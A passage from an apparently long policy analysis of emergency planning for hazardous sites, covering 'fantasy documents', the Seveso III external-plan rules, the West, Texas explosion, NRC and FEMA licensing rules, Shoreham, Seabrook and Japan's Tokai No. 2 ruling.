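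In *Mission Improbable*, published eleven years before the spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans like this "fantasy documents". He used the term for plans that have no chance of success against disasters organisations cannot control, but that reassure the public and the organisations themselves. Grist (2010) interviewed him about BP while the oil was still flowing, and reported that he applied the term to most corporate contingency plans. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, recounts one of its examples, the United States Postal Service's plan for nuclear war. The plan set out the chain of command and the replacements for dead officials, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters.

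In Guillén's summary, Clarke traces fantasy documents to conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts and protest groups, all of which want something in writing. Clarke does not attribute the documents to lying executives. Companies also base their plans on disasters they understand. An electricity company that restores power after storms every year uses the same blueprint for a reactor accident, although it may have learned little about radiation from storms.

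His most detailed evidence comes from an earlier oil spill, in March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost about 260,000 barrels. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke compared the response with the plan of Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, which was responsible for the first response. State regulators had insisted, apparently over strong objections from Alyeska, that the plan include a spill of 200,000 barrels. Alyeska supplied two pages of detail, prefaced by its belief that such a spill was highly unlikely, and the state approved the plan. The scenario assumed calm seas, light winds, good visibility and perfect communication among all the agencies. Booms (floating barriers) and skimmers would arrive within five hours, and crews would recover half the oil at sea.

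On the night of the spill, the booms were not on the barge that should have carried them, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Alyeska's full crew took at least 14 hours to reach the ship. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, and would have needed nearly 500,000. For the first two days, the weather was as good as the plan assumed, but the response still failed. On the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour stopped all work.

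The regulators had improved the planning basis without improving the response. They could have discovered the shortage of dispersant by counting the drums, but Clarke doubts that any amount of boom could have held a slick of that size with the technology of the time. If he is right, no honest plan could have passed a test of implementation for this accident. A regulator that approves an optimistic plan anyway avoids choosing between refusing permission, making the accident less likely or smaller, and letting the activity go ahead while admitting that nobody can clean up the worst spill.

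### What planning achieves when the text fails

Part of the case for planning is that writing a plan makes people from the plant and the fire brigade meet, walk round the site and argue about who does what. They may remember each other's names and where the valves are long after they have forgotten the text. The Joint Research Centre's criteria rest partly on this idea. According to them, regular communication is the key to fitting the internal and external plans together, and good drills should make the right actions automatic.

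The Alaskan evidence for this is mixed. A state official who boarded the Exxon Valdez knew whom to call, and woke Alyeska's president by radio telephone. The president allegedly found the report unbelievable and went back to sleep. Alyeska had planned to have booms in place at the Sawmill Bay salmon hatchery within six hours of even a 4,000-barrel spill, but nobody protected the hatchery until local fishermen pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. The fishermen had worked together before but had no part in the official plans. This suggests that contacts and habits are useful, but that people develop them more by working together than by filing documents.

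Macey (2011), in *Environmental Crisis and the Paradox of Organizing*, describes a further difficulty from the response in the Gulf. In a large response, many teams divide the work and must then combine it under great uncertainty. Information loses detail as it passes between teams, and responders find plausible explanations for ambiguous data so that they can resume interrupted tasks. Knowing one another helps but does not remove the problem.

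A bad plan can also do harm. Guillén complains that Clarke never quite decides whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters more likely. Guillén suspects they make disasters more likely, because people who trust the plan become less vigilant. Alyeska's history is consistent with this suspicion but does not prove it. The company once had a team that worked only on preparing for and responding to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties. Clarke attributes this to growing confidence in the system, though a wish to save money would have produced the same result. Clarke does not reject all planning, and Guillén notes that Clarke's book includes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm.

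### Telling a usable plan from a paper one

A reviewer can start with the plan's assumptions, which are unrealistic if everything goes well in every scenario. A usable plan allows for darkness, bad weather, a power cut or an accident during a shift change, all of which the Joint Research Centre recommends for drills. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to explain and justify the limits they have assumed, such as the number of buildings affected, the number of casualties and the length of the emergency.

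An inspector should be able to trace each claim to something that can be counted or visited. To test BP's claimed recovery rate, an inspector could ask which vessels would do the work, where they were moored, how soon they could arrive and how much oil they would collect in rough water. ONR looks for written agreements with the outside bodies on which the operator depends. A few telephone calls would have revealed that the marine biologist named in BP's plan was dead. References to animals that do not live in the area suggest that someone copied the text from another plan.

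The staff on shift must also be free to start the emergency procedures without first asking senior management. An official close to the Alaskan spill compared the organisations involved to a pilot who loses an engine and radios the airline's chief executive to ask what to do. The first item in Annex IV, on who may start the procedures, is meant to prevent such delays, but it helps only if the person named believes that stopping production on a false alarm will not end their career.

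Drills ought to lead to changes in the plan. If the two workers take fourteen minutes to reach the chlorine valve, the operator should move the equipment, add staff or recalculate the size of a leak that lasts fourteen minutes. If years of drills have led to no such corrections, the drills were probably too easy or nobody used the results.

The most useful plans also state what the operator cannot do. If the staff of a chlorine plant can stop a leak from a pipe but not from a split tank, the operator should write that in the plan, because the public authority has to prepare for the gas that the staff cannot contain.

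## Drawing up the public authority's external plan

The town has to deal with any gas that the chlorine plant's staff cannot contain, but its planners at first know very little about the danger. They depend on the operator to describe the possible accidents, and the Seveso III directive gives them two years from receiving that information to write the external plan.

Article 12 calls for the "necessary information" but does not specify who decides when it is complete. If an operator gives too little detail about its worst possible accident, the planner must either ask for more, which takes time, or guess. Doherty and Wood report that Seveso inspectors from several countries found it a significant challenge to choose the accidents for an external plan. Many also thought that operators' safety reports contained too little information to judge emergency planning.

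Once the accidents are chosen, much of the remaining work is getting other bodies to accept tasks. The police have to agree to close the roads, and the hospital has to say how many people with damaged lungs it could treat. In Great Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require the local authority to consult the operator, the environmental regulator, the services that would respond, and whichever members of the public it considers appropriate. In England it must also consult the national health bodies.

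The public may get to comment later than the directive intends. In the Netherlands, officials put a new plan on display for six weeks after the regional board has adopted it, according to *Beantwoording EU vragen rampbestrijdingsplannen* (2023), a set of answers to European Union questions by the Dutch expert centre Landelijk Expertisecentrum Industriële Veiligheid. Officials respond to objections and may amend the plan. Residents can therefore still point out problems of detail, such as a footbridge that has closed, but only after the main choices have been made.

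### What the plan has to contain

Part 2 of Annex IV lists seven items, some of which mirror items on the operator's list. The operator's plan covers how the operator will send an early warning, so the external plan must cover how the authority will receive one and then call out its own people. For the chlorine plant, this could be a control-room number that someone answers all night and a list of whom the control room calls next. The plan must also identify who may start it and who takes charge off site, either by name or, more safely, by position, because people change jobs.

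The authority must plan how to coordinate the resources the plan needs and how to help inside the site, where the town's fire crews may well have to work. Its measures outside the site must include responses to the major accidents in the safety report, and must consider the environment and accidents that spread from one plant to another. The plan must also provide for telling the public, and neighbouring businesses that the directive does not cover, what has happened and what to do. For a chlorine leak, that might be to go indoors and shut the windows. If an accident could affect another member state, the plan must include arrangements for informing that country's emergency services.

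Like the operator's list, this one contains no numbers. Six of the seven items in the European Union directive begin with "Arrangements for", and a planner could satisfy most of them with general statements, such as that the police will manage traffic. The list does not require an estimate of how long it would take to evacuate a care home, for example. Article 12 of the directive makes restoring and cleaning up the environment one of the aims of emergency plans, but none of the seven items deals with it directly.

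### When the authority may do without a plan

Under the directive, a decision to excuse a site from having an external plan must be reasoned and based on the safety report. The directive sets no other test, so countries have used several.

The most common reason for excusing a site from an external plan is that an accident's effects would stay inside the site boundary or pose no risk to health or the environment, according to the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Authorities have also said that a site has no vulnerable neighbours, that a possible accident would have limited effects, or that dangerous substances are not always on the site. In the preceding period, some said that another plan, such as the fire brigade's, already covered the accident. The Czech Republic had excused 20 percent of its upper-tier sites by the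 end of 2014, compared with a European Union average of 4 percent.

Britain uses a single, stricter test. Under the Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *COMAH Competent Authority process for exempting a local authority*, the site must be "incapable" of creating a major accident hazard beyond its boundary. Anyone can apply for an exemption, but the operator or the local authority usually does. Inspectors consult the specialists who assessed the safety report, and a team leader decides, normally within four months. They review the exemption every five years, or sooner if the plant changes significantly.

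The British test should also hold up better over time. An exemption based on what the plant can do stays sound until the plant changes, which the operator will know about. An exemption based on empty land next door fails when someone builds houses there, and the operator may have no reason to tell the regulator. One weakness in the British procedure is that the guidance describes no way for a neighbour to challenge an exemption, although the local authority and the operator can challenge a refusal.

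### Who writes the plan

In Great Britain the local authority writes the plan. It must finish within six months of receiving the information, or nine if the regulator agrees in writing, although the directive allows two years. Hungary also sets a six-month limit, while Malta allows the full two years.

In France the external plan is drawn up by the prefect, who represents the national government in each department. The prefect also directs the response to a major accident, so the office that approves the plan has to carry it out. A British council drawing up a plan knows its own streets better, but it cannot command the police or the ambulance service and must persuade them. The Dutch assign the planning to fewer, larger bodies. Their 25 safety regions, run jointly by groups of municipalities, also handle the fire service and crisis management, and together they plan for about 265 upper-tier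 sites.

American practice depends on the hazard. For a reactor, FEMA reviews the state and local plans and can find a plan adequate and workable, adequate but in need of corrections or proof before anyone can call it workable, or inadequate. If a plan is not ready for review, FEMA sends the NRC a list of milestones for finishing it.

For chemical plants, the local emergency planning committee required by the 1986 Act writes the external plan. A state commission appoints the committee's members, who include local officials, firefighters, health workers, journalists and people from the companies. The committee brings the right people together but has no authority to command them.

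### Who pays

In Britain, the 2015 regulation *Fees payable to local authorities* lets a local authority charge the operator for preparing, reviewing and testing the external plan, including the cost of arranging for other responders to join the test. The fee may not exceed what the authority reasonably spends on that site, and the invoice must set out the work done. The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, has proposed an hourly charge for its own work on external plans. If an operator does not pay, the authority can recover the money only as a civil debt.

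American utilities pay for the federal review of off-site nuclear emergency plans. Under *Fee for Services in Support, Review and Approval* (1991), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, FEMA charges the utility the full cost of its work on each site, at an hourly rate that began at $39. This work includes reviewing plans, designing and judging exercises, appearing in licensing hearings, and providing repeat exercises and technical help after a poor performance. Because a utility may have to pay for a county's mistakes, it has a practical reason to help the county prepare. The fees reimburse only FEMA, so the county has to find other money for its own planners.

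The local committees for chemical hazards have the weakest funding, because Congress gave them duties without a dedicated federal budget. Some states charge companies a fee for filing their chemical inventories and pass part of the money on to the committees. Elsewhere, a committee may depend on spare county money and volunteer members. A committee in a rich county with a large refinery can probably hire a planner, but one in a small farming county with a single fertiliser store probably cannot, even though residents there may live just as close to the hazard.

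### How many sites have a plan

At the end of 2014, 88 percent of upper-tier sites in the European Union had an external plan and 407 sites had none. Three years earlier, 93 percent had one. These figures come from *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a study by the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler for the European Commission.

The share of sites with plans fell less than the reported figures suggest. The 12 percent without plans included 187 sites that authorities had excused, about 4 percent of the total, whereas the earlier figure of 93 percent appears to count excused sites as if they had plans. Counting excused sites as lacking plans in both years gives about 89 percent for 2011, so the real decline was about one percentage point. In its report for 2015 to 2018, the European Commission made a similar error in the other direction. It described 5 percent of sites without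 a plan as an improvement on 12 percent, when the comparable earlier figure was 8 percent.

The share of sites with neither a plan nor an exemption is a better measure:

| End of period | Sites with neither a plan nor an exemption | Share of upper-tier sites | Plans tested in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 307 | 6–7% | 73% |
| 2014 | 407 | 8% | 75% |
| 2018 | more than 200 | 5% | 77% |
| 2022 | no count published | 4% | 79% |

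The longer trend is clearly good, since 1,099 sites had no plan in 2005. The trend in the testing column is less certain. The European Commission says reviewing and testing dropped in 2019 to 2022, mostly because of Covid-19, even though its figure of 21 percent untested is slightly better than the one in the previous report. The two reports may have used different totals.

The numbers also include plans that were not yet legally due. In 2014 Malta lacked plans for four sites, or 44 percent of its total, but three of them had just moved into the upper tier and were still within the two-year deadline. Belgium, France, Italy and Luxembourg said that information had arrived late or that they were still processing it. Greece lacked plans for 31 percent of its sites and gave no explanation. Estonia had one national plan covering all its sites, which the consultants counted as no plan at all.

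For 2019 to 2022, Dutch regions reported 27 sites without a plan, but only seven formal decisions that a plan was unnecessary. Their most common reason for a missing plan was that an accident would be too small to need one. In one case, the heat from a fire would reach only an empty pasture. Some of these sites may therefore be exempt in practice without the reasoned decision that the directive requires.

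Operators have done better than authorities at emergency planning. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) explains that the Commission had stopped asking about internal plans and safety reports because earlier reviews had found no systematic shortcomings. The comparison is rough, since member states report on themselves and a plan that exists may still be poor. But it fits the incentives, since operators, unlike councils, can lose their permission to operate.

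The Commission also found no evidence that missing or untested plans had led to more major accidents. This is weak reassurance, because an external plan is meant to reduce the harm to neighbours after an accident has started. Accidents that reach the neighbours are rare. From 2019 to 2022, the reported accidents killed 39 people on site and one person off site, and injured 28 people off site. These are too few cases to tell from the accident record whether the plans work.

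### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a storage and distribution business in the small town of West. The town's volunteer firefighters went to put it out. About twenty minutes after the first emergency call, some thirty tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The blast killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board dedicated its report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), to the 15 who died.

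The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that McLennan County had no emergency response plan and that the community did not know about the hazard, according to the Fort Worth Business Press' *West fertilizer plant blast that killed 15 ‘preventable,’ safety board says*. The county's local emergency planning committee had no plan for the plant, 27 years after Congress created such committees.

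The fire department was no better prepared. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that it had done no planning or training for a fertiliser fire at the site. Chemical Processing's *Remember The West Fertilizer Explosion* reports the further conclusions that the firefighters probably did not know the fertiliser could detonate and that they never set up a system of command at the scene. The company had stored the fertiliser in plywood bins in a building without automatic sprinklers.

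The company should have supplied some of the missing information. The Baylor Lariat, a student newspaper, quoted an investigator who criticized how the company had reported its ammonium nitrate to the county. But anyone who looked could have learned of the danger. An ammonium nitrate explosion in Toulouse, France, had killed 31 people in 2001. In 2009, a fire involving the same material in Bryan, also in Texas, had led officials to evacuate residents over a wide area.

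Firehouse's *Feds Critical of West Firefighters' Tactics at Plant Blast* (2016) reports that board officials said the firefighters should have let the plant burn while residents evacuated. That advice could have fit on one page of instructions, and it might well have saved many of the responders, who died because they went towards the fire. It would have helped the town less, since twenty minutes is very little time to move people whom nobody had warned or prepared. The damage to houses depended more on earlier decisions about where to build, and the board also criticised the lack of zoning around the plant.

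In January 2016 the board sent the fire department a recommendation on planning and training. The department described what it had done since the explosion, but it has not answered the board's later requests for information, and the board has no power to make it reply.

### How shortages show up in a plan

A planner without good information tends to write in general terms. The plan may name chlorine but not the quantity, or give the same advice for a toxic cloud as for a warehouse fire. Estonia's national plan was an extreme case of this. Many Dutch regions test a generic plan built on a few basic accidents. This is a sensible way to save effort when ten fuel depots are similar, but the plan will be a poor guide for a site that stores something else.

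Lack of money is harder to see in the text, because planners can write that the council will sound the sirens even if it has no working sirens. A reviewer has to ask whether the sirens exist, who maintains them and when anyone last tested them. Postponed tests are another sign. When member states explained to the Commission why plans had gone untested from 2019 to 2022, they cited shortages of money and staff, and also information that they had never received.

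Understaffing often leads to outdated telephone numbers, missed review dates and one officer holding three posts in the same emergency. One country told the Commission that it could not test its plans because its emergency services were mostly volunteers and tests were difficult to organise. If volunteers cannot attend a test scheduled months ahead, the planner should not count on a full crew on a weekday morning, when most of them are at work.

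The same gap in a plan can have different causes. If a county's plan does not mention ammonium nitrate, for example, the operator may never have reported it, or the committee may have received the report but had nobody to read it. A reviewer can usually find out which by asking the county for everything the operator sent and the dates it arrived.

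## Whether operation must wait when the external plan is missing or inadequate

When a county's emergency plan is missing or inadequate, the regulator has to decide whether the plant may run in the meantime. Making the licence depend on the plan lets the county stop the plant by never writing one, but without that condition, people may live for years beside a hazard that nobody is ready to protect them from.

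If a town council has not finished its emergency plan for a chlorine plant, the remedy depends on the reason. The council may be trying to keep the plant out, it may have no money for a planner, or it may believe that no plan could get people away from a chlorine cloud in time. Money would help a council that cannot afford a planner, but a council that thinks escape is impossible is in effect objecting to the site.

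The NRC wrote its 1980 rule assuming that state and local governments would cooperate. After governments near two nearly finished plants refused, the NRC later said this assumption may have been optimistic.

### How the federal finding works

*Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness* (eCFR, 1983) sets out how FEMA judges state and local plans. Only a state can apply for formal approval, and its application must include the local governments' plans and a statement that the state considers them adequate. FEMA's regional office compares the plans with the planning standards, watches a joint exercise and makes sure there is a public meeting near the plant. Headquarters then decides whether the plans would protect the public and whether the governments could carry them out.

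A state that is slow to apply does not delay the licensing case, because the NRC can ask FEMA for a finding on the plans as they stand.

The NRC makes the final licensing decision, but FEMA's finding is a rebuttable presumption in the hearing. If FEMA has found a county's plan workable, the utility can rely on that finding, and a resident who doubts that the county has enough buses must produce evidence of a shortage. If the finding is unfavourable, the utility must rebut it. In 1980 the presumption covered only whether the plans were adequate, but it now also covers whether the governments could implement them. This gives FEMA considerable influence over a question that is hard to answer from documents, even though under the Code of Federal Regulations it bases its finding primarily on a review of the plans.

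### Four months to correct a running plant

In 1979, the NRC considered a rule that would have automatically shut down an operating reactor if the NRC had not concurred in the state and local plans by a deadline, unless the plant received an exemption. State and local governments and the industry preferred a more flexible version, and some commenters warned that automatic closure could do unnecessary economic and social harm. In the text that Cutchin circulated, the commissioners treated shutdown as one of several possible penalties.

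The result was the four-month correction period. When it ends, the operator can make the same arguments against a shutdown that an applicant with deficient plans can make for a licence. eCFR's *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* applies the same clause to reactors licensed under the new Part 53. Even during the four months, the NRC can order an immediate shutdown if public safety requires it.

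The NRC was using the procedure by 1982. After FEMA listed significant deficiencies in a letter of 2 August, the NRC told an operator that it would consider a shutdown if they were not corrected within 120 days. It wanted a written account of the operator's plans within 30 days.

FEMA has a separate four-month period for the state. If FEMA decides that an approved plan no longer works, it notifies the governor and withdraws approval after four months, unless the state has corrected the problem or submitted an acceptable plan to correct it. A state that submits such a plan gets a negotiated timetable, which can be longer than four months. If the NRC waited for FEMA to withdraw approval before starting its own four-month period, eight months could pass before anyone considered closing the reactor.

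Four more months is a reasonable allowance for a county that has lost its planner or needs new sirens. It does little when a county has decided not to plan, because the extra time will not change that decision.

### The second option that Congress allowed

Congress had provided for missing plans before the NRC finished its rule. In the NRC's authorisation act, signed on 30 June 1980, Congress preferred a state or local plan that met federal standards. Without one, the NRC could still license a reactor if a "State, local, or utility plan" gave reasonable assurance that operating the reactor would not endanger the public. The legislators said they did not want to penalise an applicant because a state or locality had submitted no plan or a poor one.

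Congress renewed the provision twice, in laws of 1983 and 1984, and then let it expire. The NRC's own rule had only a general clause on deficient plans. It did not explain how to judge a plan written by a utility alone, a question nobody had to answer until a county refused to take part.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham reactor in Suffolk County, on the north shore of Long Island, 55 miles from New York City. Newsday reports that the plant was originally expected to cost $65 million to $75 million and open in 1973. Construction took until 1984, so the decisive argument about emergency planning came when the plant was almost complete.

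The company said the county had cooperated with it for 12 years. Then, in 1983, the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that residents could not be safely evacuated in an accident. It also ended the county's planning because it believed that adopting any plan would mislead people into thinking they were protected. The legislators had a serious case based on geography. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that officials pointed out that water surrounds Long Island on three sides and that its roads are crowded even on an ordinary day.

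According to Kiwix's copy of the Wikipedia article *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, Governor Mario Cuomo ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan sponsored by the company. Supporters of nuclear power sued the county and lost. Although the federal government could license the reactor, a federal court held in March 1985 that a county may refuse to take part in off-site planning without violating the supremacy of federal law or the applicant's constitutional rights, according to ELR's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1985).

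LILCO therefore wrote its own off-site plan, in which its employees would do much of the work that police and county officials normally do. This raised the question of whether a private company may direct traffic or tell the public to leave. LILCO asked the NRC's licensing board to dismiss ten objections about its legal authority without a hearing, and Suffolk County and the State of New York opposed the request. The company also had to test the plan without the county. Roberts (1986) noted in a White House memorandum, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, that local officials typically take part in the exercise the NRC requires before it grants a licence, but that Suffolk County had refused.

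In 1986 the NRC ruled that it was legally obliged to consider LILCO's plan even though the plan could not meet all of the detailed standards, most of which assume cooperation with governments. It also reasoned that law and public trust would oblige the county and state to help in a real accident, and that they would use the company's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". This reasoning became known as the realism doctrine.

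### The 1987 rule and the case against it

In 1987 the NRC put the doctrine into its regulations for every plant. An applicant can now get a licence without the governments' participation if it shows that their refusal is wholly or largely the reason it cannot comply, that it has made a sustained, good-faith effort to involve them, and that its own plan provides adequate protection. The NRC judges the applicant's plan by the standards for a government plan, but allows for what the refusal has made impossible and for the applicant's efforts to compensate.

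The proposal drew about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 signed form letters and petitions with 16,300 names. Illinois urged the NRC not to adopt it, arguing that state and local participation was essential to planning. The NRC replied that it did not yet know whether participation was essential, because no licensing case had reached a final decision on a plan written without it. It also denied that the rule guaranteed a licence to any plant, or that its 1980 rule had given states a veto. In 1980 the commissioners had said that local inaction might restrict some reactors, and the NRC now emphasised the word "potential" in that statement.

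Massachusetts, New York, Suffolk County, several towns and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Boston. The court ruled against them on 6 September 1988. It considered two assumptions separately. Hardly anyone disputed the first, that officials would do their best to protect the public. The challengers disputed the second, that officials would follow a company plan they had rejected. The court replied that a government's opposition to planning does not show how it would behave in an accident, and that an official with only one plan available would probably use it. Evidence in the record also showed that governments preferred a planned response to an improvised one.

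The court's prediction about officials' motives is plausible, but it is much less clear that they could carry out the plan well. A police chief whose officers have never practised the plan may want to follow it but not know which junctions to close. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rule also assumed governments would have the resources to comply. The court did not read the rule that way and declined to decide the issue, so its judgment offers little reassurance on this point.

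Opponents can rebut the assumption that officials would follow the utility's plan. The rule's example is a state or local government offering, in good time, a workable plan of its own that it would actually rely on. That option suits a government with a better plan, but Suffolk County argued that no adequate plan could exist. The court noted that other evidence could also rebut the assumption, and the NRC has agreed that unusual difficulty in evacuating a site is relevant to judging a plan. A county that thinks no plan would be adequate therefore does better to argue its case in the hearing than to rely on its refusal to take part.

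### Why Shoreham closed

In May 1988, while the challenge to the rule was still before the court, LILCO agreed in principle to give up the plant. In 1989 the governor and the company's chairman signed a final agreement to close it. The NRC had by then accepted the company's emergency planning, and it granted a full-power licence that April. Richard Kessel, a former head of the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal with LILCO.

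The county's refusal therefore did not legally block the licence, but it contributed to years of delay at a finished plant that was earning nothing, while the company also faced a hostile state government. In 1980 the commissioners had listed a state's decisions on finance and electricity rates among the ways it could already restrict a reactor, and New York could use those decisions to bargain.

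According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, LILCO had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on Shoreham, and a state agency was to acquire it for one dollar. Newsday reported that the cost had reached $6 billion by 1994 and that electricity customers were paying most of it. Those customers included many of the residents the county had set out to protect.

### Seabrook

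The Seabrook reactor is on the New Hampshire coast, and its ten-mile zone extends into Massachusetts. New Hampshire supported the plant and prepared a plan for its own part of the zone. Massachusetts withdrew from planning after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, so the utility wrote the plan for the Massachusetts towns. The NRC granted a full-power licence in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation later that year.

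The NRC applied the same rule to both reactors and licensed both. But the government opposing Shoreham also regulated the utility and could offer it a settlement, while Massachusetts had no such power over a plant in New Hampshire. Two cases cannot prove that this difference decided the outcomes, since the companies' finances and the local roads also differed, but they suggest that the governments' power came only partly from the rule on emergency plans.

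### Federal agencies as a substitute

On 18 November 1988, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12657, which gave companies in LILCO's position another source of help. The order applies when state or local governments "decline or fail" to plan adequately or to take part in exercises (Reagan Library, 1988). FEMA must then be ready to arrange whatever the public would need, including warnings, evacuation help, shelters and care in federal hospitals. If no competent state or local authority is available in an accident, FEMA must take command of the off-site response or delegate that role to another federal agency.

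FEMA's regulation for carrying out the order, known as 44 CFR Part 352, appears in eCFR's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). It covers governments that refuse to plan, and also those whose plans have serious faults that they have shown neither the commitment nor the ability to correct in time. The procedure has several steps:

- The utility's chief executive certifies in writing that such a situation exists, and documents the company's requests to the governor or local officials and their answers.
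- FEMA notifies those governments within 5 days, and they have 10 days to give their side. FEMA also asks the NRC for advice.
- FEMA decides within 45 days of receiving the certificate, although it can extend its deadlines by up to 30 days in total. If it agrees with the utility, federal agencies can start giving technical advice.
- Federal staff, vehicles and buildings require a second decision. The utility must first make the greatest feasible use of its own resources and try to obtain help from governments and volunteers.

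Federal resources are a last resort, and once an emergency starts, FEMA must hand its tasks to state and local officials as soon as it can. It must also seek repayment from the utility and, where the law permits, from the governments that did not take part. In principle, a county that refuses to plan could therefore be billed for the work federal agencies did in its place.

The arrangement partly answers the objection about resources, because the plan can count on federal hospitals and vehicles and not only on local goodwill. But a federal team may take hours to reach an area it does not know, and the order requires FEMA to assume, as the 1987 rule does, that local officials would generally follow the utility's plan. FEMA must also evaluate the plan as though a state had submitted it, even though FEMA may have helped write it. If it did, it has less reason to find fault than an outside reviewer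 would. The NRC's separate judgement provides some check, but the NRC relies heavily on FEMA for off-site matters.

### Japan and the Tokai No. 2 ruling

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reviews a reactor's design and the operator's measures for controlling an accident, but not the evacuation plans. Prefectures and municipalities within about 30 kilometres of the reactor write those, with help from the national government. A reactor can therefore pass its safety review before these plans exist.

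On 18 March 2021, the Mito District Court barred the Japan Atomic Power Company from operating Tokai No. 2, a reactor north-east of Tokyo with more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometres. Only five of the 14 municipalities in that area had drawn up evacuation plans, and the court found problems even in those. The court reasoned that protection against a nuclear accident consists of several layers, and that residents face an unlawful danger if the last one, emergency response, is missing. It did not fault the regulator's review of the reactor itself.

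The ruling had much the same effect as an American licence condition, but it came from a civil court after the regulator had approved the reactor's safety. The company appealed, and the case was still before the Tokyo High Court when last reported in 2025. The injunction does not bind the company unless it becomes final. In any case, the reactor has not run since the March 2011 earthquake, and the company has had to repair faults in its new sea wall.

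Other judges have been less willing to stop a reactor because of its evacuation plan. Neighbours of the Onagawa plant in northern Japan brought a case on that ground alone. The Sendai District Court dismissed it in 2023, and the Sendai High Court upheld the dismissal in November 2024. The Mito ruling shows that a Japanese court can make a reactor's operation depend on the evacuation plan even though its licence does not, but operators and residents cannot yet assume that other courts will do the same.

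Local governments near Tokai No. 2 also have influence outside the courts. Under a 2018 agreement, the company needs the understanding of the host village and five nearby municipalities before restarting the reactor. This comes close to the veto that the NRC refused to give American counties.

### Three designs compared

These cases and the Seveso system suggest three basic designs. The law can make the external plan a precondition for operating, allow the operator to supply a substitute, or leave the operator's permission legally independent of the authority's plan.

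| Design | Who can block operation | Who is exposed | Who has reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The authority, by not planning, and the regulator | The operator and its customers, who may pay for an idle plant | The operator, and any authority that wants the plant |
| Operator's substitute | The regulator, if the substitute is not good enough | Neighbours, who depend on officials using a plan they may never have practised | The operator, and an authority that dislikes the operator's plan enough to write a better one |
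| No link | Nobody, on the ground of the external plan | Neighbours, if the authority is late or does nothing | The authority, because of its legal duty and its voters |

If permission to operate does not depend on the external plan, each side answers only for what it controls, which is fair to a company that has done its share. The European figures give this arrangement some support, since by 2022 only 4 percent of upper-tier sites had neither an external plan nor an exemption. But people living near those sites still lack the protection of a plan, and no operator loses permission to operate as a result. McLennan County still had no plan for the fertiliser depot at West after 27 years. A government could reduce the problem without closing plants by having another authority write an overdue plan and charge the one that failed to do so. That would deal with neglect, but not with sites where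 evacuation is impossible.

If the operator can substitute its own emergency plan for the missing public one, a government that opposes a plant for other reasons, such as its cost, cannot use emergency planning to stop it. The public also gets some preparation where it would otherwise have none. But the people who would have to close the roads and open the shelters may see the plan for the first time during the accident. Exercises with company employees can test sirens and telephone lines but reveal little about how well the county police would perform. A substitute is therefore most convincing for tasks the operator can carry out itself, such as buying sirens or hiring buses, and weakest for tasks that need public authority.

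Only making an adequate external plan a precondition for operation gives the operator a strong reason to care about the town's plan before the hazard exists. The commissioners expected this effect in 1980, when they observed that a utility might supply staff or equipment to a government that could not afford them. The drawback is that one county can hold up a plant that a whole region depends on for electricity. Defenders can answer that the county's residents bear the risk of an accident, but Shoreham's customers outside Suffolk County also paid for the county's refusal.

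Much of the damage at Shoreham came from the timing. The NRC had made only a limited check of off-site planning before construction, so the county's final refusal came after the company had spent most of the money. Current American rules allow an earlier decision. An applicant can include complete emergency plans in its request for an early site permit, which approves a location before anyone builds there, and the NRC must decide whether those plans offer reasonable assurance. The NRC must also make this finding before it issues a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. A county that believes its roads could never carry an evacuation can therefore object while the applicant can still choose another site.

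An early decision does not ensure that the county's sirens will keep working or that its drivers will stay trained for the next forty years. A precondition therefore also needs a correction period, like the American four months, and a regulator willing to act when it ends. It is hard to tell from the rule whether the NRC would act, because the commissioners can accept "other compelling reasons" for continued operation, which could include a region's need for electricity.

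## Linking the two plans through alerts, command and joint exercises

A county that has every document the operator sent can still learn of an accident too late. The external plan is useful only if someone at the plant recognises the emergency, calls the right number and gives officials enough information to act. American reactor rules set time limits for most of these steps.

### From the first reading to the sirens

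A reactor operator must declare an emergency when conditions pass a limit written into its plan, called an emergency action level. For example, a broken pipe inside the reactor could raise the pressure past such a limit in the containment building, the heavy shell meant to hold in any release. *Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Production and Utilization Facilities*, an appendix to the NRC's reactor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the time limits for declaring the emergency.

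| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Control-room staff | See that pressure has passed the action level |
| By 2:15 | The person in charge of the site's response | Classifies and declares the emergency |
| By 2:30 | The operator | Notifies state and local authorities |
| By about 2:45 | State and local officials | Decide, sound the sirens and start giving instructions |

If everyone took all the time allowed, the public would hear the sirens 45 minutes after the first reading. The last 15 minutes are a design objective for the warning system in urgent cases. In slower accidents, officials have time to consider whether to use the sirens at all. In the fastest accidents the NRC plans for, the cloud could already be moving before the sirens sounded. That is one reason the operator must declare an emergency as soon as it has identified the class, even if some of its 15 minutes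 remain.

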